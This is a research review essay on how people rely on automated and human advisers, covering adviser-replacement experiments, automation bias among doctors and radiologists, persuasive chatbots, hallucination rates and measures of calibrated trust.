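In the other task, participants saw the same graphs with different stories attached. One graph showed deaths from starvation in the two largest refugee camps in Uganda, and the participant had to decide how to split the next food shipment between them. Logan was now a doctor with ten years at the United Nations refugee agency, and the program was called ReliefLytics. The feedback screen counted each percentage point of error as 100 deaths. Prahl analysed the answers of 367 people, of whom 108 switched from a human adviser to a machine and 106 from a machine to a human.

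Prahl aimed to vary "task demonstrability", or how far one person can show another that an answer is right. It is much easier to show that a sum is correct than that a musical performance is good. Prahl expected people to prefer a human's advice on the refugee task because it seemed to require judgements about the value of life. But the change of story mainly raised the stakes. On a seven-point scale, agreement that the task was more about human life than money averaged 5.6 for refugee aid and 2.9 for the hospital. Agreement that the task had no right answers averaged only 2.6 and 2.3, understandably, since the feedback screen in both tasks told participants how wrong they had been.

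Replacement had no detectable effect on overall use of advice. In the first ten forecasts, people gave advice somewhat more weight in the refugee task (0.561) than in the hospital task (0.521), but within the refugee task they did not detectably favour the human. Prahl also found almost nothing in the phases that had produced clear results in the hospital task, such as the first few forecasts and the period after bad advice. This seriously limits the hospital findings, because the graphs, the quality of the advice and the timing of the errors were the same in both tasks, yet a new story apparently removed the machine's early lead and its steeper fall.

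People's opinions of their advisers did change. The table shows how the average answer to each question changed from the first adviser to the second in the refugee task. The two emotion rows use a five-point scale.

| Question | Machine replaced human | Human replaced machine |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser's expertise | −0.44 | +0.04 |
| Usefulness of the advice | −0.32 | +0.06 |
| Adviser thinks the way I do | −1.16 | +0.46 |
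| I owe the adviser something | −0.96 | +0.74 |
| Positive emotions | −0.34 | +0.09 |
| Negative emotions | +0.10 | −0.05 |
| I could fault the adviser for mistakes | +0.70 | −0.13 |

The changes in ratings of expertise, usefulness and similarity that Prahl takes as evidence of a contrast effect would probably have occurred without one. Participants in both tasks already rated human advisers as more expert and more useful in the first ten forecasts, before any replacement. If everyone rates humans 5 and machines 4.6 regardless of order, people who move from a human to a machine will lower their rating by 0.4, even if they never compare the two.

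Ratings of expertise fell by 0.44 when a machine replaced a human but rose by only 0.04 when a human replaced a machine. A contrast effect could explain this difference, but the same figures would appear if people rated humans 0.24 above machines and also marked down any second adviser by 0.20. To find a contrast effect in opinions, researchers would need to compare ratings of a machine that followed a human with ratings of a machine that came first. Prahl doesn't report that comparison.

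The hospital ratings don't help much either. Participants rated the quality of the program's advice 0.21 lower than that of the surgeon it replaced, but they also rated a second program 0.19 lower than the first.

### Emotions, obligation and blame

The most consistent difference was in how much people felt they owed the adviser. They felt they owed a machine less than the human it had replaced, and they felt they owed more when a human replaced a machine. In the hospital task, the change was also about 0.9 in both directions. Logan did not exist and contributed only a number on a screen, but participants seem to have imagined a person going to some trouble for them, which a program can't do.

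The evidence on negative emotions is weaker than the abstract of Prahl and Van Swol's 2021 article suggests. The abstract reports that decision-makers felt more negative emotions when a machine replaced a human. In the dissertation's figures for the refugee task, that rise was 0.10 on a five-point scale (p = 0.06), compared with 0.14 when one human replaced another, and either rise could be due to chance. The evidence that positive emotions such as gratitude fell is much stronger. Anxiety also rose slightly, by 0.13, after a machine replaced a human in the refugee task. In the hospital task, replacing a human with a machine produced no clear change in any of these emotions, but people who moved from one program to another became more irritated.

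The dissertation is inconsistent about blame. Prahl writes in the text that participants blamed the second adviser less in every group, but his table shows blame rising by 0.70 in the refugee task and 0.35 in the hospital task when a machine replaced a human. The table's caption explains the minus sign in two opposite ways, although the figures for obligation make sense only if a positive number is a rise. Prahl and Van Swol settle the matter in their 2021 abstract, which states that people faulted the adviser more when a machine had replaced a human.

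Some of that increase may come from the change of adviser itself. In the refugee task, blame also rose by 0.40 when one human replaced another, perhaps because participants had now dealt with two unreliable advisers. Prahl suggests that people fault a machine more freely because it has no feelings to hurt.

### Opinion of an adviser and use of its advice

After the change, participants in the refugee task thought the machine was less expert and less useful than the human it had replaced, and they enjoyed its advice less, but they used that advice about as much. In the hospital task, none of the ratings or emotions predicted how much weight a participant gave to advice.

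Across the two tasks, there was one small link with the second adviser, where each additional point of rated expertise went with 0.026 more weight of advice. At that rate, the 0.44 drop in the machine's rated expertise would reduce its influence by about 0.01, which is too little for an experiment of this size to detect. People can therefore rate an adviser much lower and still use its advice almost as much.

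Prahl offers several explanations. Few participants knew anything about ordering surgical supplies or running a refugee camp, so they may have thought the program a poor substitute for Logan but still better informed than they were. They may also have rated one ability and relied on another, for example by doubting that a program understands what a death means but trusting it to extend a line on a graph. The timing of the questions may have mattered too, because participants rated each adviser only after it had given bad advice, whereas the average weight of advice included the earlier period of good advice.

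The first explanation seems the most useful, because it suggests when the gap would close. People who know the work well can rely on their own judgement instead of the adviser's, so a poor opinion of the machine should affect their decisions more. Prahl expected experts to react differently to replacement but did not test any.

Other research also finds a loose connection between what people think of a machine and what they do with it. *Exploratory Models of Human-AI Teams* (2024) cites recent meta-analyses as challenging the assumption that trust in an AI system leads people to rely on it.

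PsyPost's *Trust in human vs AI teammates depends on team size, study finds* describes an experiment in which participants playing a software developer trusted a human teammate more than an AI one and found the human more similar to themselves. The teams performed equally well with either. In a second experiment, with 318 people and teams of three instead of two, neither trust nor performance differed between human and AI teammates.

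The title of Prahl's refugee study, "Utilized but Despised", overstates the dislike, since most ratings moved by less than half a point, but it does identify a practical problem. If a hospital tracks only how often managers use the program, it won't learn that they miss the surgeon, and if it relies only on surveys, it may wrongly conclude that they have stopped following the program's advice.

### Problems with the replacement experiments

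No group kept the same adviser for all 20 forecasts. The abstract of Prahl and Van Swol's article refers to participants who had "a machine advisor only" or "a human advisor only", but according to the dissertation, these participants also switched to another adviser of the same kind after the tenth forecast. The experiments can therefore compare different kinds of change, but they can't measure the effect of changing advisers against keeping the same one. If people become more confident in their own forecasts with practice, or get tired, that affects every figure for the last ten forecasts.

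The explanation for the change was also strange. Participants read that "due to time constraints" the researchers had not been able to get the first adviser's figures for every forecast, which might be true of a busy surgeon but is odd for a program. More importantly, nobody in the story had lost a job or decided that a machine could do the surgeon's work more cheaply. An employee who believes her employer has pushed out a colleague to save money may resent the new program, while one who believes the program is more accurate may welcome it. We cannot learn about either reaction from these experiments, and participants could not miss a fictional surgeon as they would a real colleague.

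The two studies in the dissertation overlap as well. The second study compares refugee aid with a hospital task whose groups contain 73, 82, 77 and 76 people, the same numbers as in the first study. These are almost certainly the same participants, so the hospital results in the second study don't confirm those in the first. The separate set of participants who received reasons with their advice provides some confirmation, but only of the difference between machines and humans. Everyone in that set changed from one kind of adviser to the other, so their results can't show whether a machine does better or worse because it replaced a human.

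Prahl also ran many tests, including 40 comparisons between first and second advisers on emotions, obligation and blame, and he did not correct these for their number. About two would be expected to look significant by chance alone. About a dozen did, so most of the pattern is probably real. The differences in felt obligation are too large to be due to chance, but the rise in anxiety could easily be.

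### When AI replaces a teammate

Most later experiments have replaced teammates, who act for themselves, rather than advisers. In *Super Mario Meets AI*, Dell'Acqua, Kogut and Perkowski (2025) set up small "laboratory firms" whose teams played a cooperative game on a Nintendo Switch. According to Michael Roberto's blog, humans played the first six rounds together, and an AI player replaced one human in each team for the next six. The AI was the better player on its own, but the teams did worse at first and recovered only after several rounds.

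Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that the losses were especially large in teams of low or medium skill. Coordination failures increased, and people trusted their team less and put in less effort. In an interview, *When AI Teammates Come on Board* (2024), Kogut says that 84% of respondents preferred human teammates, although the whole team earned bonuses for good performance.

To test whether any new player would disrupt a team, the researchers also introduced new human players at random. Prahl's same-kind replacements served the same purpose for advisers. Kogut said in an interview that all-human teams playing alongside a team with an AI member also did worse in the first round after the change, and contributed as much to their firm's overall decline as that team did. Difficulty coordinating with an AI player can't explain this, because the all-human teams didn't have one.

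The game teams struggled most at the beginning, whereas Prahl's participants used the new machine most readily then. The difference probably comes from the machine's role. A forecaster can take a good number from a program without otherwise adjusting to it, but a player has to learn how a new teammate moves. An organisation that replaces an adviser who also shares the work, such as a senior nurse who advises colleagues and treats patients beside them, might see both patterns at once.

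Findings also differ on how opinions change over time. *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025) compared ten all-human teams with twelve that had a supposed AI member, which a person was secretly operating. After the first session, people rated the "AI" as less helpful and a weaker leader than a human in the same role. By the third session, the ratings were about equal. Since a human was in control in both cases, much of the initial gap presumably came from the label. But in *AI-teaming*, a review of research on mixed teams, Schmutz, Outland and colleagues conclude that trust in AI tends to decline over time because people initially overestimate what it can do. Both could be right if experience brings opinions closer to the machine's real performance, whether people first rate it too low or too high.

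*The Impact of AI on Team Cooperation* (Huang, Long and Pi, 2026) describes an experiment that includes the comparison Prahl's lacked. The design has 400 people play Guandan, a Chinese card game for two pairs, in one trial round and two formal rounds. After the trial round, some keep their partner, some get a new human partner and some get an AI. Half of each group also learn how their partner performed in the trial round. Comparing the three groups should separate the effect of losing a partner from the effect of getting a machine, although one round gives people very little time to become attached to a partner. The public registration, from May 2026, contains no results.

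## Over-reliance on an automated adviser

In Prahl's experiments, a screen told participants after every forecast how far off the advice had been, and their use of the program fell as soon as it failed. Few bank clients or hospital patients get such feedback. A person can follow a bad recommendation for years without finding out, so nothing prompts them to rely on the adviser less.

### Why a more accurate adviser can bring little gain

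Suppose a human adviser is wrong in 20% of cases, and his client notices and corrects half of these errors, so 10% of her decisions are wrong. The firm then replaces him with a program that is wrong in only 10% of cases. The client trusts the program more and checks it less, so she catches one error in ten, and 9% of her decisions are wrong. Her error rate has fallen by only one percentage point, even though the program makes half as many errors as the human adviser did.

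If the adviser errs at rate $e$ and the client catches a share $c$ of the errors, then

$$\text{final error rate} = e\,(1 - c)$$

A program with an error rate of 12% would still be far more accurate than the human adviser, but 10.8% of this client's decisions would be wrong, slightly more than before the replacement. A firm that compares only the two advisers' accuracy won't notice the increase, because the harm comes from the errors the client doesn't catch.

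These figures are invented, and they leave out the good advice that a client probably also rejects if she is suspicious enough to catch half of an adviser's errors. Say she wrongly overrules the human in 5% of the cases where he is right, and the program in 1%. That adds 4 points to the human's total and 0.9 to the program's, so the totals become 14% and 9.9%, and the replacement looks worthwhile again. Whether she objects to bad advice matters more than how often she objects.

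Some evidence suggests that people are less cautious with a more accurate aid. Participants in a simulated air traffic control task had to detect conflicts between aircraft, helped by an aid that was right either 75% or 95% of the time. *Automated decision aids* (Strickland, Boag and colleagues, 2023) reports that, compared with working unaided, people were more accurate when the aid was right and made more errors when it was wrong. They trusted the 95% aid more, and it had a larger effect on their choices. According to a model fitted to their answers and response times, people mostly treated the 75% aid as an adviser, whereas the 95% aid's output fed directly into their decisions. Relying more on a better aid is sensible, but it makes people less likely to reject the aid's advice on the rare occasions when it is wrong.

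### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation and later found it in medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, takes its clearest experimental estimate from an older study by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which made the product seem reliable, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

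| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were right, so experience helped mainly when they were wrong. A hospital that looked only at days when the suggestions were right might conclude that its senior radiologists added nothing. The figures overstate the harm from wrong suggestions because they compare radiologists' accuracy with wrong suggestions to their accuracy with right ones, rather than to their accuracy with none. The radiologists would have misread some of these mammograms without any suggestion.

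### Learning that a chatbot is unreliable

Unlike a system that only suggests a mammogram rating, a chatbot can also argue for its answer. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments on whether people learn to discount a chatbot that keeps misleading them. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question was whether a billiard ball is smoother than the Earth would be if shrunk to the same size.

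Participants then discussed five of the questions, for up to five minutes each, with an advisor that they knew might not always be correct. In the first three experiments, the advisor was GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model since withdrawn, and the researchers told it which answer to argue for. Over the first four questions, the advisor established a track record, such as being right every time or wrong every time. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

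The third and most demanding experiment had 420 participants, all undergraduates. The fifth question they discussed was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, and the chatbot argued for the wrong answer. Half the groups had learned the correct answer after each earlier conversation. Some groups had no conversation and saw only a one-line hint with the chatbot's answer. The table shows how many people gave up their correct answer.

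| Form of advice | Outcome feedback | Adviser right four times | Adviser wrong four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation | No | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint | Yes | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint | No | 19% | 16% |

When people received feedback, they relied much less on a chatbot that had misled them. Without feedback, the chatbot's record made no detectable difference, and the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be chance. The first two experiments showed the same pattern on questions where participants were unsure of their answers. With feedback, the chatbot persuaded 95% of people if it had always been right and 61% if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 90% and 89%. The 61% overstates the chatbot's influence, because people this unsure would often have switched answers anyway. Jones and colleagues put that chance at about 40%.

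Feedback helped people avoid the bad chatbot, but it also seems to have made them more likely to follow the good one when it was wrong. When the good chatbot's four earlier successes had been confirmed, 67% of people gave up a correct answer on its advice, compared with 38% when they had not been confirmed. Jones and colleagues don't test this difference separately, but with about 50 people in each group it is probably real. Everyone who switched over-relied, because their own answer was better than the advice. But it is hard to call them foolish, since the chatbot had been right four times out of four, and about 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. They had learned from feedback how good the chatbot was on average, but little about when to doubt it.

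People sometimes noticed bad arguments even without feedback. On the first question of the second experiment, the chatbot persuaded 88% of those who disagreed with it when it argued for the truth and 54% when it argued for a falsehood, although the third experiment found no such gap on its first question. Participants in the second experiment also rated the misleading chatbot as wrong more often than the helpful one. Yet by the fifth question, the misleading chatbot persuaded them just as easily as the helpful one did. Prahl's participants likewise rated the program below the surgeon but kept using its forecasts.

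A chatbot that is wrong every time is artificial, but this strengthens the result in one way, because four errors in a row should be easier to notice than a good adviser's occasional error. In other ways, the experiments probably exaggerate over-reliance. The researchers had told the chatbot to make the best case it could for falsehoods, and the questions were puzzles with nothing at stake, not even extra pay for a correct answer. People might check more carefully when choosing a mortgage, for example.

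### Chatbots and human advisers

The fourth experiment compared GPT-5, a newer OpenAI model, with human advisers. The participants were American adults recruited online, and all of them received feedback. Across all conversations, including those in which the adviser defended the answer the participant already held, 83% of people ended up agreeing with the chatbot and 65% with a human. On the first question, among people who disagreed with their adviser, the chatbot persuaded 83% and the humans 50%. No adviser had a track record at that point, so the chatbot's advantage can't have come from trust built up over time. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in chatbots starts high and "is lost rather than gained".

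The human advisers were other participants. They had no special knowledge of the questions, and they argued against their own first answer about half the time. When the researchers gave them a true answer to defend, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the chatbot. One said, for example, that helium lets a balloon defy gravity. The chatbot also wrote messages about four times as long and used mathematics in 59% of conversations, compared with 13% for the humans. We can therefore learn little from this comparison about how a chatbot would compare with an expert adviser, such as a surgeon.

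The experiment establishes that a fluent, well-informed chatbot can out-argue an ordinary person from the first conversation, which matters to anyone whose alternative to a chatbot is a friend or a colleague from another department. It doesn't show that people prefer advice labelled as coming from a machine, because the researchers didn't tell participants what kind of adviser they had. Of those who talked to the chatbot, 94% guessed correctly, but those who talked to a human did no better than chance.

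### Errors that people can see and errors that they can't

These results can be reconciled with the evidence from Dietvorst and colleagues and from Prahl that people judge machines harshly for their mistakes. People can judge a machine only for the errors they see, and in both sets of experiments the researchers showed participants the errors almost immediately.

Participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments were less easily persuaded by a chatbot that had made mistakes. In the first experiment, a chatbot that was right half the time persuaded 77% of those who disagreed with it on the first question and 54% on the fourth. In the fourth experiment, a perfect record increased the chatbot's persuasiveness far more than the human advisers'. On the last question, the chatbot persuaded 90% of people if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time, while the human advisers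 persuaded 51% and 45%, respectively. Perhaps people expect a machine's past performance to continue, or perhaps the humans' muddled explanations offset the credit they got for being right.

Outside the laboratory, feedback on advice may arrive late or never. A saver buys a fund on an app's recommendation, and a year later it has lost money, but so has the whole market. A woman who takes a chatbot's advice to stay in her job never learns how the other job would have gone. A patient who recovers after following advice to rest might have recovered without it. But the hospital manager who orders gloves can compare each month's forecast with the number used, so her job is one of the safer ones for replacing a human adviser with an automated one.

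The same clients may therefore follow hundreds of poor recommendations that they don't recognise as poor, then abandon the app over a single error that reaches the newspapers. A bank that judges its adviser by complaints will mainly hear about the errors that clients notice.

When people get no feedback, using advice may itself raise their confidence. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked people to plan events such as a camping trip or a staff retreat. In their second study, they randomly assigned 300 people to receive an AI's plan or to work without one. Those who received a plan became more confident in both the AI and themselves. The researchers had removed a key step from each AI plan. People who relied on the plans wrote more detailed answers, but they didn't check the plans thoroughly and didn't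 notice the missing step.

### Chatbots that guess

A chatbot could make up for some of the missing feedback by admitting when it doesn't know, but many models have tended to guess instead. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures this with factual questions on more than 40 topics. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of the questions a model fails to answer correctly where it gives a wrong answer instead of declining. The firm's *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that, when the test launched, all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly.

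A model with a hallucination rate of 50% can be wrong in only a quarter of the answers it gives. Suppose it knows the answers to 60 questions out of 100. Of the other 40, it guesses wrongly on 20 and declines to answer 20, so 20 of its 80 answers are wrong. If a second model knew just as much but had a rate of 4%, fewer than 3% of its answers would be wrong. A client could follow the second model almost blindly, but she would have to work out which quarter of the first model's answers to reject.

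The firm's questions are hard, and in October 2026 it removed those that had become too easy for the models, so wrong guesses are presumably rarer in everyday use. A low rate isn't enough on its own, since a model could achieve one by declining to answer nearly every question. But an organisation choosing an automated adviser should consider this rate alongside accuracy, because clients are poor at catching confident errors themselves.

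### Advice about personal problems

Many people now take personal problems to chatbots, although the outcomes of advice on such problems are especially hard to judge. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, with 2,302 people in Britain. Most participants spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, then a popular OpenAI model. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of them said they had followed its advice, as did 59.5% of a control group who had talked to it about their hobbies.

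Immediately after the conversation, the people who had discussed a personal problem had slightly lower well-being than the control group, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. Giving the chatbot personal details about participants raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%.

This is evidence of reliance but not over-reliance, because nobody showed that the advice was bad. The researchers screened every message and replaced the harmful ones, which they put at 0.09% of the total. Participants also reported their own behaviour, and the control group's 59.5% suggests that people are fairly ready to say they followed advice.

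Luettgau and colleagues are more worried that people followed advice about as often when the stakes were high. More than 60% did so even when the recommended action was costly or hard to reverse, which the researchers see as a possible sign of poor calibration. That seems too quick, because higher stakes don't make an adviser less reliable, and good advice is most worth following when a lot depends on it. People should put more effort into checking advice as the stakes rise, for instance by asking a doctor as well, but the trial's figures on following advice don't show whether they did.

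### Members of the public using chatbots for medical advice

People can also fail to benefit from a good adviser because they can't get the advice out of it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain one or two of ten medical scenarios each, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants had to name the conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the rest used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

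Working alone with the full scenario, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. In conversations with participants, they mentioned one in only 66% to 73% of cases, and fewer than 34.5% of the participants' final answers included one. Participants without a language model had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with those who used one. The groups did not detectably differ in their answers about what to do next.

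Accuracy was therefore lost at two points. First, people often left out important facts. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the story. Second, people failed to pick out the right suggestion. The models suggested an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions that participants finally listed, 38.7% were correct, which is barely better than choosing at random from the models' suggestions.

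This complicates the sum at the start of the section, which treated the error rate as a fixed property of the adviser. A program that errs in 5% of cases when it has all the facts may err in 30% when a worried client decides which facts to mention. A good human adviser knows how to ask for the missing facts. The models in this trial are now old, and newer ones may be better at asking for them, but a firm would have to test that with its own clients. Bean and colleagues found that neither medical exam questions nor simulated patients predicted how well the models would do with real people.

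### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Professionals should be better able than patients to spot an error. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial run in Pakistan from June to August 2025. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, the 44 doctors had each completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six fictional cases and could consult GPT-4o, which about 70% did. One group received sound suggestions, while the other received some in which the researchers had inserted serious errors.

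Patel reports in the newsletter *AI-Rx* that the doctors who received errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3% for diagnostic accuracy, while the others scored 84.9%. If the whole difference came from the three flawed cases, the loss on each was about 23 points. The doctors had training and were completely free to ignore the chatbot, but neither was enough to protect them. However, the comparison group had good advice, which probably raised its scores, so the trial doesn't show whether doctors with a partly faulty chatbot do worse than doctors with no chatbot.

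In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated whether tumour cells made up more or less than 25% of a tissue sample, and then saw an AI's estimate. Wrong advice overturned a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. The 7% is a share of all assessments, including the many in which the AI was right or agreed with the expert, so the share must be higher among cases where the expert was right and the AI was wrong.

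*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 46 doctors in dermatology from 21 countries. The doctors answered exam-style questions alone, then again after seeing an answer from CORA, an AI system that cites medical sources. When a doctor's first answer was right and CORA's was wrong, the doctor gave up the right answer in 17 of 48 cases (35%).

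Doctors kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the sources CORA cited supported its wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and the doctors judged the sources for themselves, so a persuasive answer may have made its sources look better. Even so, citations may falsely reassure the people who are careful enough to read them.

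Nearly all of this evidence comes from written cases in which researchers planted errors or selected the questions. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients that found no sign that doctors simply adopted a chatbot's assessments. A statistical classifier could not distinguish notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help from notes by doctors who didn't, and the two sets did not differ significantly on diagnosis, tests or treatment. This is some evidence against wholesale copying, but the notes would also look alike if the chatbot usually agreed with the doctors. It is also weak evidence about what happens on the rare occasions when the chatbot is badly wrong.

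### The cost of ignoring good advice

The errors that people make by following automated advice have to be weighed against the errors that the advice prevents, because an organisation could eliminate over-reliance by persuading everyone to ignore the machine. In Chanda and colleagues' study, doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw CORA's answers. They changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones.

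The paper's counts also show what the doctors missed. In 171 decisions, the doctor was wrong at first and CORA was right.

| Situation | Decisions | Doctor ended up using the better answer | Doctor did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, CORA right | 171 | 110 | 61 |
| Doctor right, CORA wrong | 48 | 31 | 17 |

These doctors lost 61 correct answers by rejecting good advice and 17 by accepting bad advice. They failed at almost the same rate in both cases, about 35%, but had far more chances to reject good advice because CORA was usually right. As advisers become more accurate, the balance will tend to shift further towards rejecting good advice, even if doctors become no more stubborn. But we shouldn't assume that it has already shifted that way everywhere. In the pathology study, wrong advice overturned 38 correct judgements, while correct advice rescued only 29 wrong ones.

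Other trials suggest that doctors often fail to benefit from much of an AI's accuracy. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnoses, although the model performed strongly on its own. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI's opinion came first or second, but they did not clearly outperform the AI alone. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most such trials use written cases, so doctors cannot examine or question a patient.

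A hospital might improve on these results by telling its doctors to accept whatever the machine recommends, but it would lose the benefit of what the doctors know. On Chanda and colleagues' counts, doctors who copied every answer from CORA would have scored 87.5%, about five points more than they scored using their judgement. Doctors who could tell exactly when to follow CORA would have scored 94%, because they knew enough to correct 48 of its 92 wrong answers. Doctors who always copied could also lose skill from disuse.

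## Calibrated trust: what it is, how to measure it and what improves it

Trust in an adviser is calibrated when it rises where the adviser does well and falls where the adviser does badly. A doctor who accepts every answer from an AI system and a doctor who ignores them all both have poorly calibrated trust, because neither considers how reliable the system is for the patient in question. Organisations try to improve calibration with warnings, explanations, confidence scores and training. Most of these remedies change how often people follow advice more than they improve people's ability to tell good advice from bad.

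### How trust can match an adviser

In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See describe a cruise ship, the Royal Majesty, whose navigation system malfunctioned. The crew didn't intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Some paper-mill operators made the opposite mistake and rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See attribute such failures partly to people trusting a machine too much or too little for what it can do.

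They distinguish three properties of well-matched trust. Calibration, in their narrow sense, is how well the level of trust matches the machine's capability. Trust that exceeds the capability is overtrust, and trust that falls short of it is distrust. Resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes. Specificity is whether trust attaches to a particular function or moment rather than to the machine as a whole.

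Suppose OptiLytics, the hospital's forecasting program, gives a usable glove forecast in 90% of ordinary months but in only 50% of months when a new ward has just opened. If a new ward has just opened in a quarter of all months, the glove forecasts are usable 80% of the time. A manager who expects 80% every month has the right level of trust on average, but this doesn't help her decide which forecasts to check. With better resolution, her trust would fall a long way when the program's reliability did, instead of only slipping from 82% to 78%. With better specificity, she would doubt the glove forecast after a ward opens without also doubting the syringe forecast. Her trust needs all three properties to be calibrated in the fuller sense.

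Calibrated trust is different from high trust. If an app is right 70% of the time, a bank that raises customers' trust in it from 60% to 90% has made their calibration worse. Calibrated trust also doesn't guarantee correct reliance every time. The manager is right to trust the forecast in an ordinary month, but one time in ten she will follow a bad one. To decide whether to follow advice, a client has to judge her own accuracy as well as the adviser's. An adviser who is right only 60% of the time deserves modest trust, but a client who would be right 40% of the time alone should still follow the advice.

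There is also a limit to how well anyone can judge when to follow advice. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) draws on earlier work that separates random errors from systematic ones. If an adviser's errors are random and nothing in the case hints at them, people do best by always following whichever is more accurate on average, the adviser or their own judgement. They can gain by choosing case by case only if the errors have a pattern they can learn to recognise. A remedy that doesn't help people see that pattern can therefore only make them more or less willing to follow advice in general.

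### Two measures of reliance

Asking people how much they rely on an adviser gives a rough measure of their reliance. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the correlation between people's self-rated reliance on an AI and how often they followed it was 0.43, so the ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in their behaviour. Raees and Papangelis conclude from their review that trust ratings don't show whether people rely on AI appropriately.

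Schemmer and colleagues measure behaviour instead. As in other judge-adviser experiments, a person answers, sees the advice and answers again. The researchers then calculate two rates, relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, which could more plainly be called the "switch rate" and the "hold rate".

$$\text{switch rate} = \frac{\text{wrong first answers changed to match right advice}}{\text{all wrong first answers followed by right advice}}$$

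$$\text{hold rate} = \frac{\text{right first answers kept despite wrong advice}}{\text{all right first answers followed by wrong advice}}$$

A low switch rate is under-reliance, and a low hold rate is over-reliance. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses the same two measures. Both rates exclude cases where the person and the adviser agree from the start, because nobody can tell from those whether the advice had any effect.

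Suppose a bank looks at 40 decisions in which a client and the bank's app disagreed and one of them was right. The app was right in 30 and the client in 10. The bank worries about over-reliance, so it makes clients click through two extra screens before they can accept a recommendation. It then looks at another 40 decisions of the same kind.

| | Before the extra screens | After |
|---|---|---|
| App right, client switched | 24 of 30 (80%) | 18 of 30 (60%) |
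| Client right, client held firm | 3 of 10 (30%) | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| Correct final decisions | 27 of 40 | 23 of 40 |

The screens prevented two errors of over-reliance but caused six of under-reliance, so accuracy fell. They are therefore worth using only if following bad advice does more than three times as much harm as rejecting good advice. That may be true of a recommendation to put a client's whole pension into one share, but it is probably not true of a choice between two savings accounts.

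If $q$ is the share of these disagreements in which the advice is right, then

$$\text{accuracy} = q \times \text{switch rate} + (1 - q) \times \text{hold rate}$$

Here $q$ is 0.75, so a gain of 20 points in the hold rate can't make up for a loss of 20 points in the switch rate. The same changes would have had no net effect if the app had been right in half of the disagreements, and would have helped if it had been right in fewer.

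The screens made clients more suspicious of all advice but no better at telling good advice from bad. Before the change, clients followed 80% of the good advice and 70% of the bad, since a hold rate of 30% means that they gave in the other 70% of the time. Afterwards they followed 60% and 50%, so the gap stayed at 10 points. By comparison, the doctors who used CORA followed it in 64% of the cases where only CORA was right and 35% of the cases where only the doctors were right, a gap of 29 points.

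### Warnings and extra effort

Researchers have tried many ways to widen that gap, with mixed results. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies and counted seven positive effects on appropriate reliance, five negative effects and six cases with no clear effect.

The easiest remedy to apply is a notice that the adviser can make mistakes. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research relevant to the chatbots that organisations offer to customers, patients and staff, and finds that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one study it cites, telling medical students that ChatGPT can make mistakes didn't change how they took its advice on diagnoses.

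Blanchard and colleagues separate three steps that help to explain this. A person may become sceptical of an answer, may then check it, and may then change how much she relies on it. A notice under every answer can produce only general scepticism. It doesn't tell her which answer to check or make checking easier. In another study they cite, an intervention that drew attention to sources made people more sceptical of AI but didn't significantly reduce the influence of particular false statements. Most of the research measures only reliance, so it is hard to know which step a warning usually fails at.

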